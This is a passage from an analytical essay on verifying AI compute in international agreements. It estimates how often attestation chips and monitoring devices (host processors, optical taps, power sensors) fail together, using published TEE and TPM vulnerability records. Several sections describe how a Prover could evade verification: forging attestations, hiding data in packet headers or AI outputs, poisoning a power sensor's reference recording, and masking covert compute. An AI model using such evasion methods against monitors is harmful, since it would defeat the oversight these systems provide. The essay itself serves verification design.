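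In TPM-Fail, Moghimi and colleagues recovered keys from the TPMs of two out of four makers. The four makers form six pairs. Both makers were compromised in one pair, exactly one was compromised in four pairs, and neither was compromised in the last, so β = 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3. If the timing leaks that Svenda and colleagues later found in Nuvoton's TPM count as a compromise, three of the four makers were compromised and β doubles to 2/3. Their wider survey found leaks at three out of six makers, which gives β = 2/5.

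The choice of unit affects the estimate as much as the borderline case does. Six of the eight computers in the TPM-Fail test had a leaking TPM, five of them Intel's, so counting computers would give 5/7. Counting CVE numbers would give 0, because the Intel and STMicroelectronics flaws received separate numbers.

To combine events that involved different numbers of makers, Hauge and colleagues use a weighted version:

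β = Σ [k(k − 1) / n(n − 1)] / Σ [k / n]

The numerator sums, over events, the probability that an event affects both vendors in a randomly chosen pair, and the denominator sums the probability that it affects one randomly chosen vendor.

### The events in one table

Each row below covers one root cause, except for two rows that group several single-maker events. Spectre, Branch Target Reuse and TONTOU share a row because they all exploit wrong predictions. WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop share a row because they all exploit the same design trade-off in server memory encryption. The last column gives (k − 1)/(n − 1).

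| Event | Makers examined | Makers hit | Route | Access needed | Effect on attestation | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and successors | Intel, AMD, Arm | All three | Shared design choice | Running code on the machine | – | 1 |
| Meltdown | Intel, AMD, Arm | Intel, Arm | Repeated mistake | Running code on the machine | – | 1/2 |
| Foreshadow | Intel, AMD, Arm | Intel | None | Control of the operating system | Keys taken | 0 |
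| Server memory encryption | Intel, AMD | Both | Shared design choice | Physical access and software control | Keys taken from Intel | 1 |
| EPYC Milan seed | AMD | AMD | None | Control of the server's software | Keys taken | 0* |
| Mior | AMD | AMD | None | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Forged report | 0* |
| CacheWarp, microcode signatures, StackWarp, Skyfall (four events) | AMD | AMD | None | Control of the server's software | – | 0* |
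| Downfall, TDXdown (two events) | Intel | Intel | None | Software only | – | 0* |
| ROCA | Six TPM makers | Infineon | None | The public key | Keys calculated | 0 |
| TPM-Fail | Four TPM makers | Intel, STMicroelectronics | Repeated mistake | Ability to request signatures | Keys taken | 1/3 |
| Fixed bits in Intel's signatures | Six TPM makers | Intel | None | Old signatures | Keys taken | 0 |
| CVE-2025-2884 | Seven TPM makers | AMD, Infineon, Intel, Qualcomm | Shared component | An account on the machine | – | 1/2 |
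| CVE-2026-6726 | AMD, Intel, STMicroelectronics | AMD, Intel | Shared component | Privileged access | Forged attestations | 1/2 |
| CVE-2026-6727 | AMD, Intel, STMicroelectronics | All three | Shared component, and a repeated mistake at STMicroelectronics | Privileged access | Forged attestations | 1 |
| CVE-2024-54085 (AMI firmware) | 11 brands | At least 4 | Shared component | Reach to the management interface | – | At least 3/10 |
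| PKfail | 8 brands | 6 | Shared component | Privileged access and the private key | – | 5/7 |
| Ripple20 | 44 brands | 22 | Shared component | Network access | – | 21/43 |

Asterisks mark the eight events for which no published test of the rival maker's hardware supports the zero. In each, the flaw was in one maker's own circuits or firmware, and the table assumes that the other maker's hardware was unaffected.

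Most of the brands in the last three rows were suspected because they bought from the same supplier. The calculations below leave these rows out because they show how far a flaw spreads among products that share a part, rather than the overlap between two makers chosen without knowing whether they share one. The table omits the ASPEED controller flaw because its discoverers examined no other company's chips.

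### Three ways of counting

Two groups of makers have enough events for a calculation. The first is Intel and AMD, the only pair whose status is clear, or can reasonably be inferred, across both TEEs and TPMs. Of the fifteen events that affected them in those products, eleven affected only one company (n₁ = 11) and four affected both (n₂ = 4): the memory-encryption weakness and the three bugs in the TPM reference code. This gives β = 8/19, or 0.42. Adding Spectre and Meltdown raises it only to 0.45. The second group is the TPM makers, whose six events go into the weighted formula.

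| What is counted | Intel and AMD | TPM makers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE numbers | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Events | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Events that exposed attestation keys | 0 | 0.20 |
| Events that exposed keys or allowed forged attestations | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first row counts CVE numbers, assuming one per event unless an earlier section gave a different count. For Intel and AMD, Foreshadow's three numbers inflate the single-maker count. The row leaves out the memory-encryption weakness, on the assumption that TEE.fail and DDRop, like WireTap and Battering RAM, have no CVE numbers. This gives 12 CVE numbers for one company and three for both.

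For the TPM makers, counting TPM-Fail as two flaws lowers β, while leaving out Intel's fixed-bits flaw, which the company patched without announcing it, raises β. By chance, the two errors nearly cancel here.

Counting only events that exposed attestation keys changes β the most. Five such events hit Intel or AMD, and none demonstrably exposed the keys of both. Sources disagree on whether TEE.fail obtained AMD's attestation keys as well as Intel's. If it did, β for this row rises from 0 to 2/(4 + 2), or 1/3. The TPM column isn't zero because TPM-Fail exposed keys from two TPM makers.

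The last row is the most relevant to a Verifier, because a forged attestation does the same harm whether or not anyone stole a key. In this row, the two reference-code bugs of August 2026 count as shared events. Together with the six single-vendor events, they give a common-cause fraction of 4/10.

Other judgements also change the main estimate of β, which is 0.42. Treating DDRop as a separate event raises it to 0.48. Two of the four shared events, the memory-encryption weakness and CVE-2025-2884, were much worse for one company than the other. Counting both as single-maker events lowers β to 4/17, or 0.24.

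### An interval for β

With only fifteen events, chance alone could have produced a rather different figure. A beta-binomial calculation measures this uncertainty, assuming that each event has the same unknown probability, s, of affecting both companies.

1. Start with a prior distribution, which describes what one believes about s before seeing the events. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of s between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
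2. Add the four shared events to the first parameter and the 11 single ones to the second. The result is Beta(5, 12), with a mean of 5/17, or 0.29.
3. Cut off 5% of this distribution at each end. The remaining 90% lies between s = 0.13 and s = 0.48.
4. Convert s into β. Among N events, n₂ = sN and n₁ = (1 − s)N, so the estimator becomes β = 2s/(1 + s). This gives a 90% interval for β of 0.23 to 0.65.

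Under the same distribution, there is about a 21% chance that none of the next five events will affect both Intel and AMD, so a few years without a shared event would be weak evidence that the two had become independent.

For the events that exposed attestation keys, the count of zero in five gives Beta(1, 6), with 95% upper limits of 0.39 for s and 0.56 for β. The zero count is therefore compatible with substantial overlap.

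The answer also depends on the prior. An engineer might begin from experience with other equipment. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reproduces a prior for pairs of components in US nuclear plants, Beta(0.473, 26.6), whose mean corresponds to a β of 3.4%. This prior has the weight of about 27 events, almost all of them single failures. Adding the 15 events for Intel and AMD gives Beta(4.47, 37.6), with a mean of 0.106 and a β of 19%, more than five times the prior estimate.

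### Biases and their direction

The interval covers chance and nothing else. Five other sources of error matter more, and they don't all push the same way.

Cross-vendor flaws get more publicity, so they are more likely to reach a list like the one above, which makes the estimate of β too high. If the list includes only half of the comparable single-maker events, the true n₁ is 22 and β falls to 0.27. The threshold for inclusion also raises the estimate. Adding all 55 vulnerabilities from Intel's count for 2024 as single-maker events would lower β to about 0.11, but that would overcorrect, since many of the 55 were probably minor and a fair count would have to add minor shared flaws too.

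Counting untested makers as unaffected makes β look too low. Excluding the eight events marked with asterisks leaves only three single-maker events and raises β to 8/11, or 0.73. That is too high, because some of the eight excluded flaws are specific to one company's circuits, but it is optimistic to assume that the other company was unaffected in all eight cases.

The status list for CVE-2025-2884 shows how widely estimates of β can vary for one flaw. β is 1/2 if we count only the seven makers whose status is known. Including the four uncertain makers changes it to 3/10 if none of them had the bug, or 7/10 if all of them did. Makers' answers can also arrive late. CERT/CC published its notice on 10 June 2025, but Infineon's statement naming its affected TPMs is dated 30 October.

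Undisclosed flaws could bias the estimate either way. A company can quietly repair a flaw that affects only its own products, as Intel did with the fixed bits, whereas repairing a flaw in shared code requires many companies to coordinate, which is hard to hide. The public list therefore probably omits more single-maker flaws than shared ones. But a Prover who must defeat two devices may privately hold more shared flaws than single-maker ones, because it has reason to look for shared flaws first.

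Counting a shared flaw whose exposure windows don't overlap makes β too high for an attacker who needs both devices to be vulnerable on the same day. Nuclear analysts allow for this, as Ma and colleagues describe, by giving each event a timing factor and a shared-cause factor. They count an event as a complete common-cause failure only if both factors equal 1 and every component failed outright. In the four shared events here, both companies' products were vulnerable at the same time before publication, so the correction would be small for an attacker who found the flaw before it was published. It would be larger for one who waited for the published report, because makers release fixes at different times. No correction is needed if the attacker copied keys before the fixes.

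Finally, the figures above come from rival chips that do the same job, so using them for an AI chip and a monitoring device would overstate β. The size of the overstatement depends on what the two devices have in common internally.

### Values used in engineering

Engineers use much lower common-cause fractions. The checklist in IEC 61508-6, for example, never gives more than 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms of the checklist: many of its questions are ambiguous, its scores are unexplained, and fixing one or two problems leaves the estimated fraction unchanged.

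Hauge and colleagues checked such values against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, mostly covering three or four years each. With plant staff, they reviewed the notifications and sorted the dangerous hidden failures into single and common-cause failures. They recommended β values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook.

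The choice of formula matters even with good data. Hauge and colleagues recorded 54 dangerous failures among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is. Of these, 13 occurred in three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two devices. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. Counting each event as a double failure gives 6/47, or 13%. The weighted formula gives 18% if every group is assumed to contain nine transmitters. Hauge and colleagues settled on 15%. β for shutdown valves also varied between sites, from 5% on one installation to 40% on another.

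*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) later used a β of 10% for level transmitters. Its failure rates cover 54 facilities, but its β values still draw on the field study of 12,000 notifications.

US nuclear data give lower values. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder list five successive estimates of the share of failure events that disable both members of a pair. These range from 1.75% to 4.70%, depending on the years covered, and convert to β values of 3.4% to 9.0%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, or a β of 2.1%.

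| Source | Data | β |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-6 | Expert checklist | 1–10% for sensors and valves |
| Hauge and colleagues | 12,000 notifications from six oil and gas installations | 11–20% |
| Ottermo and colleagues | Level transmitters, same field study | 10% |
| Ma and colleagues (2021) | US nuclear plants, all components, various periods from 1980 to 2007 | 3.4–9.0% |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | US nuclear plants, pumps failing to start, 2006–2020 | 2.1% |
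| Intel and AMD, by event | 15 published events | 42% |

Plant equipment has the lower β, even though redundant devices in a plant usually have more in common than two rival chips, because wear causes many single failures. Ottermo and colleagues note that engineers often assume wear to be independent between devices, while design and maintenance errors are dependent and can disable several devices together. Security flaws don't come from wear, since every one is somebody's error or design choice.

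If half of a plant's failures came from wear and β were 10% overall, β among the remaining failures would be 20%. The nuclear data suggest a similar pattern. In the 2026 paper, the prior estimates for failures caused by design, manufacturing or installation are 40% to 80% above those for all causes. In the Norwegian data, one badly designed hydraulic connection made 19 shutdown valves close too slowly.

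No engineering figure directly covers hardware like a security chip. In 2024 the nuclear regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could provide common-cause values for digital control systems, but the 2026 paper does not yet include any. The paper also treats a digital fault that disables several other systems as a dependency, which analysts should model explicitly instead of including it in β. NVIDIA's reliance on the attestation of Intel and AMD processors should be treated the same way, so the calculations above leave it out.

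Even the nuclear industry is running short of data on common-cause failures. It recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that meaningful estimates may soon need a new method.

### Can disclosures support a base rate?

Even if every calculation above is correct, a statistician could reject the result because disclosures are not a random sample and adversaries, unlike equipment failures, do not act at random. The Norwegian engineers knew how many level transmitters they had and how many hours each had run, and they tested them on a schedule whether or not anyone suspected a fault. Nobody tests security chips this way. Researchers choose a target because they have an idea for attacking it, and they publish when the attack works. The ratio of four shared events to 15 may therefore reflect the interests of a few university groups more than the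 properties of the chips.

The second half of the objection is more damaging. In a plant, β multiplies a failure rate because failures occur by chance and some fraction of them are shared. A Prover, however, chooses which flaw to exploit. If it knows of one usable flaw in both devices, the number of single-device flaws doesn't matter. The beta-binomial interval assumes that events resemble independent draws from one population, and a Prover's deliberate choice does not resemble such a draw.

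Because of this objection, 0.42 can't be read as the chance that a Prover's next attack will defeat both devices. Two weaker conclusions still hold, because they don't need a random sample. The first is that β is above zero. A β of zero would mean that no single cause ever defeats both products, and one counterexample refutes that, however it was found. The two reference-code bugs of August 2026 are counterexamples for Intel and AMD. The second is that β is below 1, since Canella and colleagues tried the leak behind Foreshadow on AMD's processors and it didn't work.

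With four shared events, a β of 0.10 requires 72 single-maker events of comparable seriousness, and the table has 11. A β of 0.01 requires 792, so using 1% for rival security chips means assuming that the list is missing about 780 serious single-maker flaws and no shared ones. Missing 61, as 0.10 requires, is conceivable, given Intel's count of 55 in a single year.

The Prover can choose which flaw to exploit, which argues for a higher β. A Prover with physical access who wants to read protected data on both Intel and AMD servers can already use the same route on both, so the share of past flaws specific to one maker offers no protection.

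For two security products of the same kind from rival makers, these bounds suggest a working value of about 0.4 for the common-cause fraction. A Verifier should check whether its plan still holds at 0.7, the figure that counts only makers somebody tested. The lowest defensible value is about 0.1, the top of the engineering range for sensors and valves.

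## What the estimates mean for pairs of attestation chip and monitoring device

The working value of 0.4 for the common-cause fraction comes from rival security chips. It needs adjusting because a Verifier would usually pair an AI chip that attests to its own work with a different kind of device that watches it. Most proposals pair the AI chip with one of four devices: the server processor that hosts it, a monitor built from bought-in parts, an optical network tap or a power sensor.

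Nobody has counted compromises of such pairs. The ranges for β below start from the record, with its biases, and are adjusted up or down for the parts and dependencies in each pair, so most of them are judgements. The joint probabilities assume that a Prover can defeat each device with probability p = 0.1. If the devices failed independently, it would defeat both 1% of the time. The joint probability stays under 2% only while β is below about 0.12. That threshold gives a rough test of Baker and colleagues' description of their layers as "largely independent".

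### The AI chip and its host processor

TEE.fail demonstrated that a Prover who forges the host processor's attestation also defeats NVIDIA's. DDRop's false measurements would probably have the same effect without a stolen key. The dependency runs only one way, so β is 0.9 to 1 if the processor's attestation is compromised and close to 0 if only the AI chip's is. The larger value determines the joint probability, which is 0.090 to 0.100. The lower bound of 0.9 is a judgement that allows for processor flaws that leak data without letting anyone forge an attestation, such as those used to steal OpenSSL keys on AMD servers.

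The on-chip layer that Baker and colleagues propose has the same structure. It relies on certificates that the AI chips sign and on secure start-up in those chips. The host processors must also start up securely, because a malicious one could give a compliant AI chip unlogged instructions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips in a cluster check one another's certificates, which would expose a rogue chip but not a forged certificate. They also note that the security problems they list for AI chips apply to the host processors. A Verifier should therefore count the AI chip and its host as one layer with two weak points.

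### A monitor built from bought-in parts

The cheapest monitor would probably combine a commodity processor with licensed firmware and a licensed network library. The TPM reference-code bugs of August 2026 could affect both this monitor and the attestation chip if their makers had copied the same code. NVIDIA and other companies sell products that include AMI's controller software, the source of CVE-2024-54085. PKfail is relevant if both makers forgot to replace a supplier's test key. Spectre matters if both devices contain fast processors and the Prover can run code on them.

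An attestation chip and a monitoring device should share fewer flaws than two TPMs do, except in secure start-up, key storage and signing, which attestation depends on. A reasonable range for β is 0.1 to 0.4, which gives a joint probability of compromise of 0.018 to 0.044. The top of the range assumes that the monitor is a second security product of the same kind as the chip, and any lower value is a judgement.

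β is higher if the monitor is the server's own management controller, because the Prover's ordinary administrator rights are enough to exploit flaws like the one in ASPEED's chips. For this arrangement, 0.5 to 0.7 seems more realistic, with a joint probability of 0.053 to 0.071.

### A tap that needs no jointly trusted processor

Another approach avoids asking the two sides to trust the same chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It gives the Verifier a hash of all the traffic, so the Prover can't later change its account of what went in or out. The Verifier never receives the traffic itself. Outgoing data passes through these steps:

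1. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet header that a sender can choose freely, since the Prover could hide messages there. The new values come from a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the warden combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The warden holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, which stops the Prover from signalling through their timing.
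3. A processor that the Verifier relies on hashes the contents and sends the hashes out over a fibre.
4. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the Prover a copy. The Prover recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left.
5. A device under the Prover's control re-times the hashes, in case the Verifier's processor is signalling too. The Verifier's processor checks the result through another splitter.

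A passive splitter divides the light in a fibre into two copies. It has no processor, firmware or key, and in its simplest form is two fused glass cores. The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the Prover has to produce the data behind them. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 such checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there is.

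None of the events that exposed attestation keys would help a Prover against this gateway, because a stolen key doesn't change the traffic that the Verifier's processor hashes. The two devices could still fail together, since both rely on hash functions and sit in the Prover's building behind the same physical security. A range of 0.02 to 0.1 for β seems reasonable, which gives a joint probability of 0.012 to 0.018. The β range is entirely a judgement, since nobody has built the gateway. Its lower end is close to the US nuclear figure for pumps that fail to start, and its upper end is the most that IEC 61508 allows for sensors.

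The way the Verifier checks the data could undo this advantage. Cankaya and colleagues leave the checking to a separate facility and refer to proposals in which the Prover reruns the computation inside a TEE that attests to the result. A Prover who could forge attestations could also falsify the rerun. β would be about 0.4 if the facility used a rival maker's TEE and up to 0.9 if it used the same maker's, giving a joint probability of 0.044 to 0.090.

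*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes a facility that avoids this dependency. It contains at least three computers with different hardware, software and supply chains: one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same inputs, and a result leaves only if they agree. If they disagree, an investigation follows.

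Each party can still use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A small trusted device gives the AI chip the inputs of a declared computation but withholds the output that the Prover declared, so a compromised chip can't copy it. The device then compares the two outputs itself. Cankaya acknowledges that the scheme depends on the three computers not having the same vulnerabilities, so they can't share much code or architecture. The formula supports this condition, since adding the third computer lowers the probability that all are compromised from 0.018 to 0.011 at β = 0.1, but only from 0.044 to 0.040 at β = 0.4.

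The gateway also has weaknesses, which affect p more than β. It can stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but not the work itself, and only if there is no other way out. The Prover could also hide messages in the AI's answers, because reruns don't reproduce those answers exactly and the Verifier has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent most of this leakage, and they cite recent work suggesting that it is feasible.

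### A power sensor

A current probe clamped around an AI chip's supply cable has even less in common with the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from an NVIDIA H200. Their classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They point out that a Prover can fake the readings the chip reports about itself, but an outsider can measure the current without the Prover's cooperation.

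In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work. The Verifier records the chip doing only permitted work, and the detector flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

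The reference recording is the weak point because it comes from the Prover's own chips. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every window of one run in which training shared the chip with permitted inference, and it raised no extra false alarms to warn the Verifier. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so testing it that way didn't reveal the problem either. A Prover could therefore defeat the sensor without any hardware flaw. If the Verifier relied on the chip's attestation to confirm what the chip was running during the recording, the sensor would depend on the chip it was meant to check.

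The amount of computation is harder to establish than the type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a Prover could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and other settings that the Prover controls, so very different amounts of work can produce the same power trace. Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work, which can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the strictest extra checks, including reruns of the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. They call this fraction β, but it is unrelated to the common-cause fraction.

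These calculations assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm. If another method confirms it, such as a rerun on the Verifier's own computers, β for the chip and sensor is probably 0.02 to 0.1, and the joint probability 0.012 to 0.018. If the Verifier relies on the chip's attestation instead, β is more plausibly 0.3 to 0.5, and the joint probability 0.035 to 0.053. This β isn't higher because the sensor might still detect that a chip was training when the Prover had declared inference. Both ranges for β are judgements.

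A low β doesn't make up for a weak sensor. Suppose the Prover can defeat the attestation with probability 0.1 and the sensor with probability 0.4. Their geometric mean, 0.2, and β = 0.05 give a joint probability of 0.046. A monitor built from bought-in parts that the Prover can defeat with probability only 0.1 would protect the AI chip about as well, even at β = 0.4.

### The pairs side by side

The table below lists what each partner may share with the attesting AI chip.

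| | Host processor | Monitor from bought-in parts | Optical tap | Power sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Different makers | Possibly the same security block | Different, if the Verifier supplies its own | No processor in the probe |
| Factory | Possibly shared | Possibly shared | Avoidable | Unlikely |
| Firmware | Separate | Possibly the same supplier | Separate | None in the probe |
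| Cryptography | Same signature method | Probably the same signature method | Hash functions, and signatures if the tap signs | Signatures, if the reader signs |
| Signing keys | Separate, but the chip's evidence relies on the host's | Separate, unless both kept a supplier's test key | Separate | Separate |
| Test laboratory | Unknown | Possibly shared | None yet | None yet |

A practical break in a shared signature method would do the most damage to the first two pairs, and less to a tap that sends its hashes over a guarded fibre or a sensor that the Verifier reads directly.

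| Partner for the AI chip | Relevant events | β | Joint probability at p = 0.1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | TEE.fail, DDRop | 0.9–1 | 0.090–0.100 | Demonstrated dependency; lower end is judgement |
| Monitor from bought-in parts | TPM reference code, AMI firmware, PKfail, Spectre | 0.1–0.4 | 0.018–0.044 | Upper end from the record; rest is judgement |
| The server's own management controller | CVE-2019-6260 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.053–0.071 | Judgement |
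| Optical tap, reruns on separate trusted computers | None | 0.02–0.1 | 0.012–0.018 | Judgement |
| Optical tap, reruns inside a TEE | TEE.fail, DDRop | 0.4–0.9 | 0.044–0.090 | Judgement |
| Power sensor, declared work confirmed separately | None | 0.02–0.1 | 0.012–0.018 | Judgement |
| Power sensor, declared work confirmed by attestation | TEE.fail, DDRop | 0.3–0.5 | 0.035–0.053 | Judgement |

### One vetted design or several

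Baker and colleagues recommend one simple, open design for all monitoring devices, vetted by both sides, mainly because a Prover has to let them into its data centre and will worry about hidden functions for spying or sabotage. A single open design is also easier to study. One interviewee described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, partly because their developers are more willing to make changes in response to the findings.

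Cankaya recommends the opposite for the digital parts, with several minimal devices from separate supply chains checking each other's outputs. An attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the verification equipment, and if every device has the same design, one successful rehearsal is enough to prepare an attack on all of them. Using several designs also lets the Verifier rely on the others while a flaw in one is being repaired, instead of leaving every device exposed.

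The choice depends on how much vetting lowers p. Suppose two devices of the same design have β = 0.9, since almost any flaw in one can also be exploited in the other.

| Choice | p | β | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design, where vetting cuts p tenfold | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| One design, where vetting halves p | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Two designs with little in common | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
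| Two designs with the overlap typical of rival security chips | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.044 |

A single vetted design is better than two designs with little in common if vetting cuts p more than about fivefold, to below 0.02. If the two designs overlap as much as rival security chips have in the past, vetting only has to halve p for the single design to match them. The Verifier should therefore find out how different the alternatives are before paying for several.

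A more capable Prover also strengthens the case for a single design. If it can defeat an ordinary device with probability 0.4, its probability of defeating both devices in a pair is 0.17 when their designs have little in common. One vetted design matches that if vetting lowers the per-device probability to 0.19, a little less than half of 0.4.

Nobody has measured how much vetting lowers p. Certification failed to catch the timing leak in STMicroelectronics' TPM, and a memory bug stayed in the TPM reference code for years after a related project had publicly fixed it. But TPMs are more complicated than a tap that only hashes packets. Cankaya cites a device for checking a processor's output whose logic takes 3,543 lines to describe, which is short enough for a mathematical proof of correctness. The Linux operating system has millions of lines, and Baker and colleagues note that researchers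 found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. Vetting could plausibly lower p a lot for a simple tap, but this is much less plausible for an AI chip.

Vetting a design also doesn't show that the factory built the chip as designed. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers one by one, scanning them with an electron microscope and comparing the scans with the published design. Inspectors can examine several copies at once, each opened to a different layer. Sources disagree on how much this would catch. Cankaya points to a demonstrated attack that changes only the chemical doping of the silicon and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that targeted scanning might reveal even some analog sabotage.

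In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues reviewed the available checks and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. They propose combining several, with neutral third parties carrying out the checks and the strictest ones applied to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. An AI chip's security block and the processor inside a tap would both get the strictest checks.

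Chips from rival designers may also come from the same factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Someone who could tamper with production there might compromise both an AI chip and its monitor. None of the recorded events involved a factory planting a flaw, so they can't be used to estimate this risk. A Verifier can reduce it by making its own monitors, which don't need the newest production technology.

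The gateway suggests a compromise in which the passive splitters follow one common design that both sides inspect, while each side supplies its own processors. Building several versions could still be too expensive if millions of devices are needed, and Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring may need one device per AI chip. If a fixed vetting budget were split evenly among three designs, each would also get only a third of the scrutiny.

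### How independent the six layers are

With careful design, an AI chip paired with an optical tap or a power sensor meets the 0.12 test. An AI chip paired with its host fails, and one paired with a monitor built from bought-in parts passes only at the very bottom of its range. "Largely independent" is therefore a reasonable goal for the technical layers, but they aren't automatically so.

Baker and colleagues concede in a footnote that dedicated security devices also have a poor record, citing TPM-Fail. One expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a part built solely to protect keys) they got hold of. They argue that separate devices are still easier to secure than AI chips, because they can be simpler, come from a supply chain the Verifier trusts and give up speed for security. This is a good argument for a lower p, but it doesn't establish a lower β.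 In TPM-Fail, STMicroelectronics' dedicated TPM leaked keys through the same kind of mistake as Intel's firmware.

Two of the layers also interfere with each other. If the AI chips encrypt the data they exchange, as a TEE normally does, a tap between them captures only encrypted data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could disclose the keys under controlled conditions, or use the TEE only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. Either way, the Verifier can't have full use of both layers all the time.

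Physical security is a shared dependency that vulnerability records hardly cover. The memory attacks on TEEs require opening the server, and Kimpson assumes that the Prover can't touch the current probe. If the same cameras and seals protect both, a Prover who gets past them can attack both devices in one visit. The ranges for the tap and the sensor are based on the assumption that this is rare.

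All four pairs also assume that the Verifier knows where the AI chips are. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong, objected that the system would miss a secret data centre unless both sides could trust a system for tracking chips. The published reply agreed that this was very important but treated it as a mainly political problem outside the proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of an agreement do. They also think new chips are practical to track because chip-making is concentrated in a few factories, even though this creates a shared point of failure.

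The record of hardware flaws has almost no bearing on β for whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which rely on people. Intelligence services do use hacking, so a repair that protects the Prover's computers could make their work harder, but this overlap is minor.

The record does bear on how much those layers would detect, because exploiting an existing flaw can take far fewer people than planting one. Six researchers carried out TEE.fail, so a Prover might need to tell only a handful of people about the hardware attack. It would still need others for the forbidden AI work. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI, 222 to Meta's Llama 3 and 712 to Google's Gemini. They warn that AI could reduce the number of engineers such projects need, although people might still build and maintain the data centres.
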